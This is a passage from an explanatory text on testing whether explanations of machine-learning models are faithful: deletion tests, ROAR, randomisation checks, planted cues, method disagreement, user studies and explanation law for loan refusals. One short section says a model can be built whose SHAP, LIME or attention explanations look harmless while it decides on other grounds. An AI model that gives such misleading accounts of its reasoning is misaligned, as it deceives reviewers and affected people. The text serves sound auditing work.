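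For SHAP's order, the average heights of the three steps are 26%, 17% and 11%, so the area is (0.26 + 0.17 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.18. The six possible orders have an average score of 0.20, and SHAP's is the lowest. A deletion score means little without a comparison like this, because it also depends on the model's starting probability.

For insertion, we start with the typical applicant and add the real values in SHAP's order. The risk rises from 10% to 21%, then 27%, then 30%, which gives a score of 0.23. These percentages match the last column read from bottom to top, because adding features in one order produces the same combinations as removing them in the reverse order.

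With images, the choice of replacement matters more. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted regions with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what is behind a small blur. For insertion they start from a blurred picture, since a classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. The two scores can also rank methods differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharply focused maps, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely.

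#### Inputs unlike the training data

A picture full of grey patches is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's accuracy might fall because the picture is strange, not because the missing pixels were important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

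"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The test is to replace the pixels that the explanation ranks highest in every training and test picture, train a new model from scratch, and check whether accuracy falls more than it does when randomly chosen pixels are replaced.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data in which only four of 16 features mattered. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until the 12 useless features were gone.

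On three image datasets, three common methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the explanations of several noisy copies of an image did much better.

ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. If the bank's model uses only the bank's own record of arrears, a correct explanation ranks that record first. But after we remove it and retrain, the new model can use the credit bureau's identical record, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing inputs in stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last copy has gone.

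*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one method's maps made it perform as well as the best methods. This may be because neighbouring pixels can make up for a few scattered gaps but not for a whole missing object. The two successful methods in the original study tended to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage could come from the shape of their maps.

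Retraining cannot test the explanation of a single loan decision, but a reviewer can make the altered applications more realistic. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) suggest changing related inputs together. For the loan, a reviewer could copy both debt and missed payments from the same real applicant.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if we replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using methods that shade an image's pixels by importance. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

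Plain gradients and GradCAM, a coarser method, passed the test. Plain gradients measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map even when all the network's weights were random.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a picture of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately, which someone looking at the map could easily have missed. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the explanations.

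A second test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. The networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

#### What counts as a change

The result can depend on how we measure similarity. Suppose an attention map gives the assistant's five passages 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16% of the attention, and after randomisation it gives them 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. The cosine similarity of the two maps is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, but their rank correlation is −1, the minimum.

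*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict in a transformer for medical images. After randomisation, the model's built-in importance maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the overlap between their top tenths of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. A version of attention rollout also had a cosine similarity near 1, even though its rankings had deteriorated.

A control helps to interpret such figures. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised a graph-based model of the Earth system with five different seeds, then compared the random models' explanations with the trained model's and with one another. The trained model's explanations were always less similar to the random models' explanations than those were to each other, so training had changed the explanations.

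Other 2026 studies have applied the test to recent models and methods. *GeoXplain* (2026) found that the maps for Aurora, a large weather model, broke down completely once the whole network was randomized, as they should. But *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that the maps from one attribution method, SplitLRP, hardly changed in some configurations, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after randomization.

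SHAP and LIME should pass this test easily, because they only query the model and so depend only on its outputs. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), a fully randomised classifier no longer responded to changes in the picture, and the LIME and KernelSHAP maps became completely flat. The test is more informative for methods that read a model's internal numbers.

Failing the test doesn't always mean a method is unreliable. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed when tested on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Chaszczewicz concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. Passing isn't enough either, because an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly.

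### Planting a known cause

We usually can't know the correct explanation of a complex model's output, but we can train a model to rely on something we chose. The bank could copy its training data, mark every loan applied for on a Tuesday as repaid, and train a new model on the copy. After confirming that changing the day to Tuesday lowers the predicted risk, it could check whether the explanations mention the day. The hint tests for chains of thought and the planted phrases for citations use the same idea.

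In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added three cues to pictures: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. A model counted as faulty if adding a cue to pictures it had assigned to other categories switched its prediction to the category linked to that cue more than 85% of the time. A normal model switched less than 10% of the time.

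The table shows the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays. The scores measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical, anything above 0.75 is high, and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
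| Faulty and normal models' maps of X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it. But they also highlighted it fairly strongly for the normal model, which ignored it, so a developer could easily reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The last row covers a developer who doesn't know about the tag and only has pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this developer. Only guided backpropagation produced highly similar maps for the two models. The other methods produced different maps, but a developer who has only the faulty model has nothing to compare them with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and gives more reason to think that some explanations can help detect unknown cues.

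They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. For a faulty model, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but not enough to reject the model. When participants knew there might be a misleading cue, the median fell to 2 only in the group shown how strongly the model responded to named concepts, including the cue itself. Testing with a planted cause therefore shows whether a method can confirm a suspected fault, which is easier than finding an unsuspected one.

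### Comparing explanations with known equations

Some systems have a known answer against which an explanation can be tested. The Lorenz-63 equations describe how three quantities, x, y and z, change over time in a simplified model of a heated fluid. The state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny difference in x or y can determine which lobe it enters.

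Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the state a short time ahead. It was very accurate, with an R² of 0.9999. They then applied seven explanation methods, including exact Shapley values, and compared the results with reference explanations calculated directly from the equations. They needed three references, because the methods answer three different questions:

- How fast does the forecast change when an input changes slightly?
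- What is that rate multiplied by the input's own value?
- How much does each input contribute to the difference from a chosen baseline, such as the average state?

Each method best matched the reference for the question it answers. Excluding one variant, the sizes of the attributions had a correlation of 0.86–0.99 with the matching reference. Their correlation with a mismatched reference was 0.19–0.33. Someone who used a single reference as the truth would have rejected several methods that were working properly.

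The explanations tended to be furthest from the references inside the lobes, where the forecasts were best. For the gradient method, this gap must come from the network, because a gradient is by definition the network's sensitivity. Small errors don't grow much inside the lobes, so the network could forecast well there without learning the right relationships.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

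The study turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one method ranks missed payments first, then debt, then income, and shows all three raising the applicant's risk. Another ranks missed payments first, then income, then debt, and shows debt lowering the risk.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 1/3 |
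| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same relative order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation probably explains little of the disagreement.

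- For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features instead of seven.
- For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large segments. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

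A more recent credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), compared overall feature rankings from SHAP and LIME. The two top-ten lists had eight features in common, but the feature ranked first by LIME was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

#### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. KernelSHAP was the favourite, chosen in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation fitted the participant's intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fitting someone's intuition makes an explanation plausible, and the other two reasons concern the method's reputation, so none of them establishes whether a particular explanation is faithful.

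Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

#### What disagreement and agreement can mean

Two explanations can differ without either being wrong. For the loan applicant, SHAP attributes an average of 10 points to missed payments, but clearing only the missed payments lowers the score by 8. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement reveals a problem only if the methods calculate the same thing. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features before comparing how each fills in missing values.

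If the methods still differ, the disagreement may reveal something about the model. *XALIGN* (2026), which compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, lists feature interactions and regions with little data among the possible causes. Averaging the rankings doesn't help, because it produces a third ranking that neither method supports (*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*).

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence. Chaszczewicz notes that using agreement to judge explanations assumes that one of the methods is already nearly right. Two methods can share a flaw, as LIME and interventional SHAP do when both use the model's scores for applicants who could not exist. Developers can also train a model to increase agreement, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a setting that controls how much the methods disagree.

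### Explanations from an interested party

Bove and colleagues warn that when methods give different reasons for a decision, a company can choose the one that suits it. Developers can also build a model whose SHAP values, LIME weights or attention maps look harmless while it decides on other grounds. A reviewer with independent access to the model therefore needs to check any explanation supplied by someone with an interest in the decision.

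A reviewer with time for only one test could choose it by method:

| Method | Most informative test | Warning sign | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Repeat with new seeds and new samples of background data | The main reasons change | Whether changing those features would alter the decision |
| LIME weights | Change the input slightly and compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs | The surrogate gets the size or direction of the change wrong | How the model treats less similar inputs |
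| Attention maps | Remove the highlighted text, then remove random text of the same length | Both removals have the same effect | Whether text that wasn't highlighted also mattered |
| Retrieval citations | Change the fact in every passage that gives it | The answer stays the same and keeps its citation | Which source the model uses when memory and the passages agree |
| Chain of thought, or a summary of it | Plant a hint that changes the answer | The text never mentions the hint | Whether the text leaves out other influences |

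## Giving an explanation to the person affected

Even a faithful and stable explanation can mislead the person who receives it. Researchers study this by showing people a model's predictions with and without explanations, then comparing what they understand and decide.

### What people do with explanations

Training in machine learning doesn't prevent mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had planted faults in its data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Five participants used SHAP and six used a GAM, a simpler type of model whose charts show each feature's effect directly.

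On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One GAM user saw the jump at 38 and decided it made sense because "the explanation clearly shows it".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately explain the score axis on a chart of a single prediction, and more than half misunderstood it completely. These figures combine both tools, but people using SHAP answered fewer questions about the charts correctly than people using the other tool. A bank should therefore not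 expect applicants to understand a waterfall plot.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SHAP values improve decisions. The 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Each case came with the model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features.

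No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50–60%. The accuracy estimates were imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible. Versions that did better on deletion and similar tests were not clearer to the participants, so those tests can't replace testing an explanation with its intended readers.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME highlights for the predicted answer were right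 88% of the time.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

Using a simpler model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated each price, including the $350,000 it added per bathroom, and others saw only the result. Seeing the calculation for a two-feature model helped people predict its outputs. But when the model greatly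 overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the calculation corrected it less than those who couldn't.

That harm almost disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model. Those shown the calculation were better at correcting the model's mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A bank could try both measures with its loan officers.

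Other evidence suggests that explanations can help. LIME helped most of the students in the husky experiment notice that the classifier relied on snow. Bansal and colleagues list several studies in which people given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people working alone. In one study, on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, a standard accuracy score rose from 0.66 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the AI alone scored 0.81, and much of the improvement may have come from its advice rather than the explanation.

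### What the law requires

Most of these studies concern people deciding whether to follow a model's output. A refused applicant instead has to decide whether to dispute the data, wait, or apply elsewhere. EU and US law both entitle that person to some explanation, but their requirements differ.

#### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

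The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

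Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision. Credit scoring of individuals is generally high-risk under the Act. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside the chapter that would be delayed, but it relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so the delay could affect it too. A bank should check the Act's current text before relying on either date. Its duties under the GDPR apply whichever date holds.

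#### The United States

Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. It generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually used, though the lender doesn't have to explain how each one counted against the applicant.

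In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, even if it used a complex algorithm that is hard to interpret, and can't just pick the closest reason from a sample form. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the withdrawal list before citing either circular. Regulation B itself requires specific reasons, whether or not the circulars are still in effect.

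### A refusal notice based on SHAP values

The first loan applicant had a 30% estimated risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone at 20% or above. Compared with a typical applicant, missed payments added 10 points, debt added 7 and income added 3. That ranking supports this notice:

> We have declined your loan application. The main reasons, starting with the most important, were:
>
> 1. Payments missed in the last two years: 3
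> 2. Existing debt: $21,000
> 3. Yearly income: $38,000

The three reasons are specific, and the bank's model used all of them. Including the amounts also lets the applicant check the reasons. Someone who missed only two payments can see that the record is wrong and dispute it.

The notice doesn't mention the comparison group, although the choice of group affects the list. We can use the earlier table of scores to repeat the calculation with two other reference applicants whom the bank would also approve. One has the same income as the refused applicant, the other has the same debt, and both are otherwise typical.

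| Compared with | Reference score | Missed payments | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical applicant | 10% | +10 | +7 | +3 |
| An approved applicant with the same income | 12% | +10 | +8 | 0 |
| An approved applicant with the same debt | 17% | +9 | 0 | +4 |

Missed payments are the first reason each time, but the second can be debt or income. The bank could add "compared with a typical applicant" to the notice, but it still has to justify using that comparison.

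The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare the points an applicant scores on each factor with those of all applicants or of applicants who only just qualified. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, so a lender using SHAP should check whether the resulting reasons match those from one of these comparisons.

The notice also doesn't show uncertainty. With a larger model, the SHAP ranking might change between runs, so the bank should check that each reason appears consistently. If two reasons have similar SHAP values, the bank could list them without ranking them.

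When features were correlated in Cickovic and Serafino's simulation, those with little or no true importance often moved into the top ranks. They suggest reporting explanations for groups of related features, but a group such as "credit record" might be too vague to count as a specific reason. The bank could use the groups for its own analysis and still name the individual facts in the notice.

### What would have changed the decision

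The applicant will probably want to know how to get the loan next time. A statement such as "we would have approved you if you had no arrears" answers that question, but a SHAP ranking doesn't show whether that statement is true.

Arrears or missed payments had the largest SHAP value for both applicants, but removing them would change the decision only for the second, whose risk would fall to 10%. The bank would still refuse the first applicant with no missed payments.

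The bank could add this to the first applicant's notice:

> If you had missed no payments in the last two years and owed $9,000 instead of $21,000, your estimated risk would have been 12%, and we would have approved the loan.

The bank can confirm this by running the model. A smaller reduction in debt might also be enough, and the bank can find out by trying amounts between $9,000 and $21,000. Cickovic and Serafino recommend this kind of "what if" test for examining models. The test also fits the Court of Justice's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result.

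However, the statement doesn't explain how much each feature contributed to the original score. It leaves out income, even though income added 3 points. No missed payments and an income of $55,000 would also have been enough, so the bank has to choose between the two statements or give both.

A longer list of counterfactuals isn't always more helpful. Bove and colleagues point out that a varied set can recommend contradictory actions. One counterfactual might suggest closing an old credit card, while another suggests keeping it to build a longer credit history. A company can also choose counterfactuals that serve its own interests. For example, a lender that sells debt consolidation might mention only debt.

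A counterfactual can be true but describe a change the applicant can't make. The model counts payments missed in the last two years, so paying the overdue amounts now wouldn't lower the count. The applicant can only wait until the missed payments are more than two years old. A $17,000 pay rise may also be unrealistic. A counterfactual about something nobody can change, such as age, is no use as advice either, though it may reveal grounds for a complaint.

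The statement also becomes less reliable over time. Before the missed payments drop out of the count, the bank may retrain its model or change its cut-off, and the applicant's other details may change. The bank should therefore date the statement and explain that it describes a past decision and doesn't guarantee later approval.

### What to tell a reader about the assistant's answer

A reader who sees links under an answer may trust it without opening them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant search results, while others came from other participants' questions.

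People trusted answers more when they had citations, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address.

The abstract reports that even random citations increased trust. The main text shows that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but it directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers that participants checked. For those answers, average trust was 7.55 out of 10 with random citations and 7.73 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a quick look at an irrelevant link's address may therefore remove the trust it adds.

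Sources can also improve people's judgement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues tested written reasoning in their own experiment. They showed AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems to people with a high-school education. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

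| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who read the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than those who saw no explanation, but about the same share of wrong ones. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could be chance.

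The results on perceived helpfulness are more worrying. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote those arguments after seeing the answers. They said the same of the actual reasoning in 56.5% of cases. When participants found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

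*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar problem with flawed reasoning. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and those with more trust noticed fewer errors. Length can also make reasoning harder to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users examined a chain of thought containing errors. Many found it too long and repetitive, and several couldn't trace its conclusions to the steps meant to support them. In interviews with 16 people, a tool that marked possible errors and showed how the steps connected appeared to help.

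For the question about the bridge and the tower, the provider could place the supporting sentence from each passage beside the date, so that readers don't have to open a link. After checking those sentences, it could add this note:

> The linked passages support both dates. The assistant may also have learned the dates in training, so the links don't show where it got them. The reasoning shown is a summary. You can check its facts and calculations, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

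The assistant can also state what would change an answer. For the number of days between the two openings, it could give both 2,138 and 2,183 and say which date for the tower each uses. The reader can then choose the date that fits the question, even without knowing why the assistant would have preferred one.
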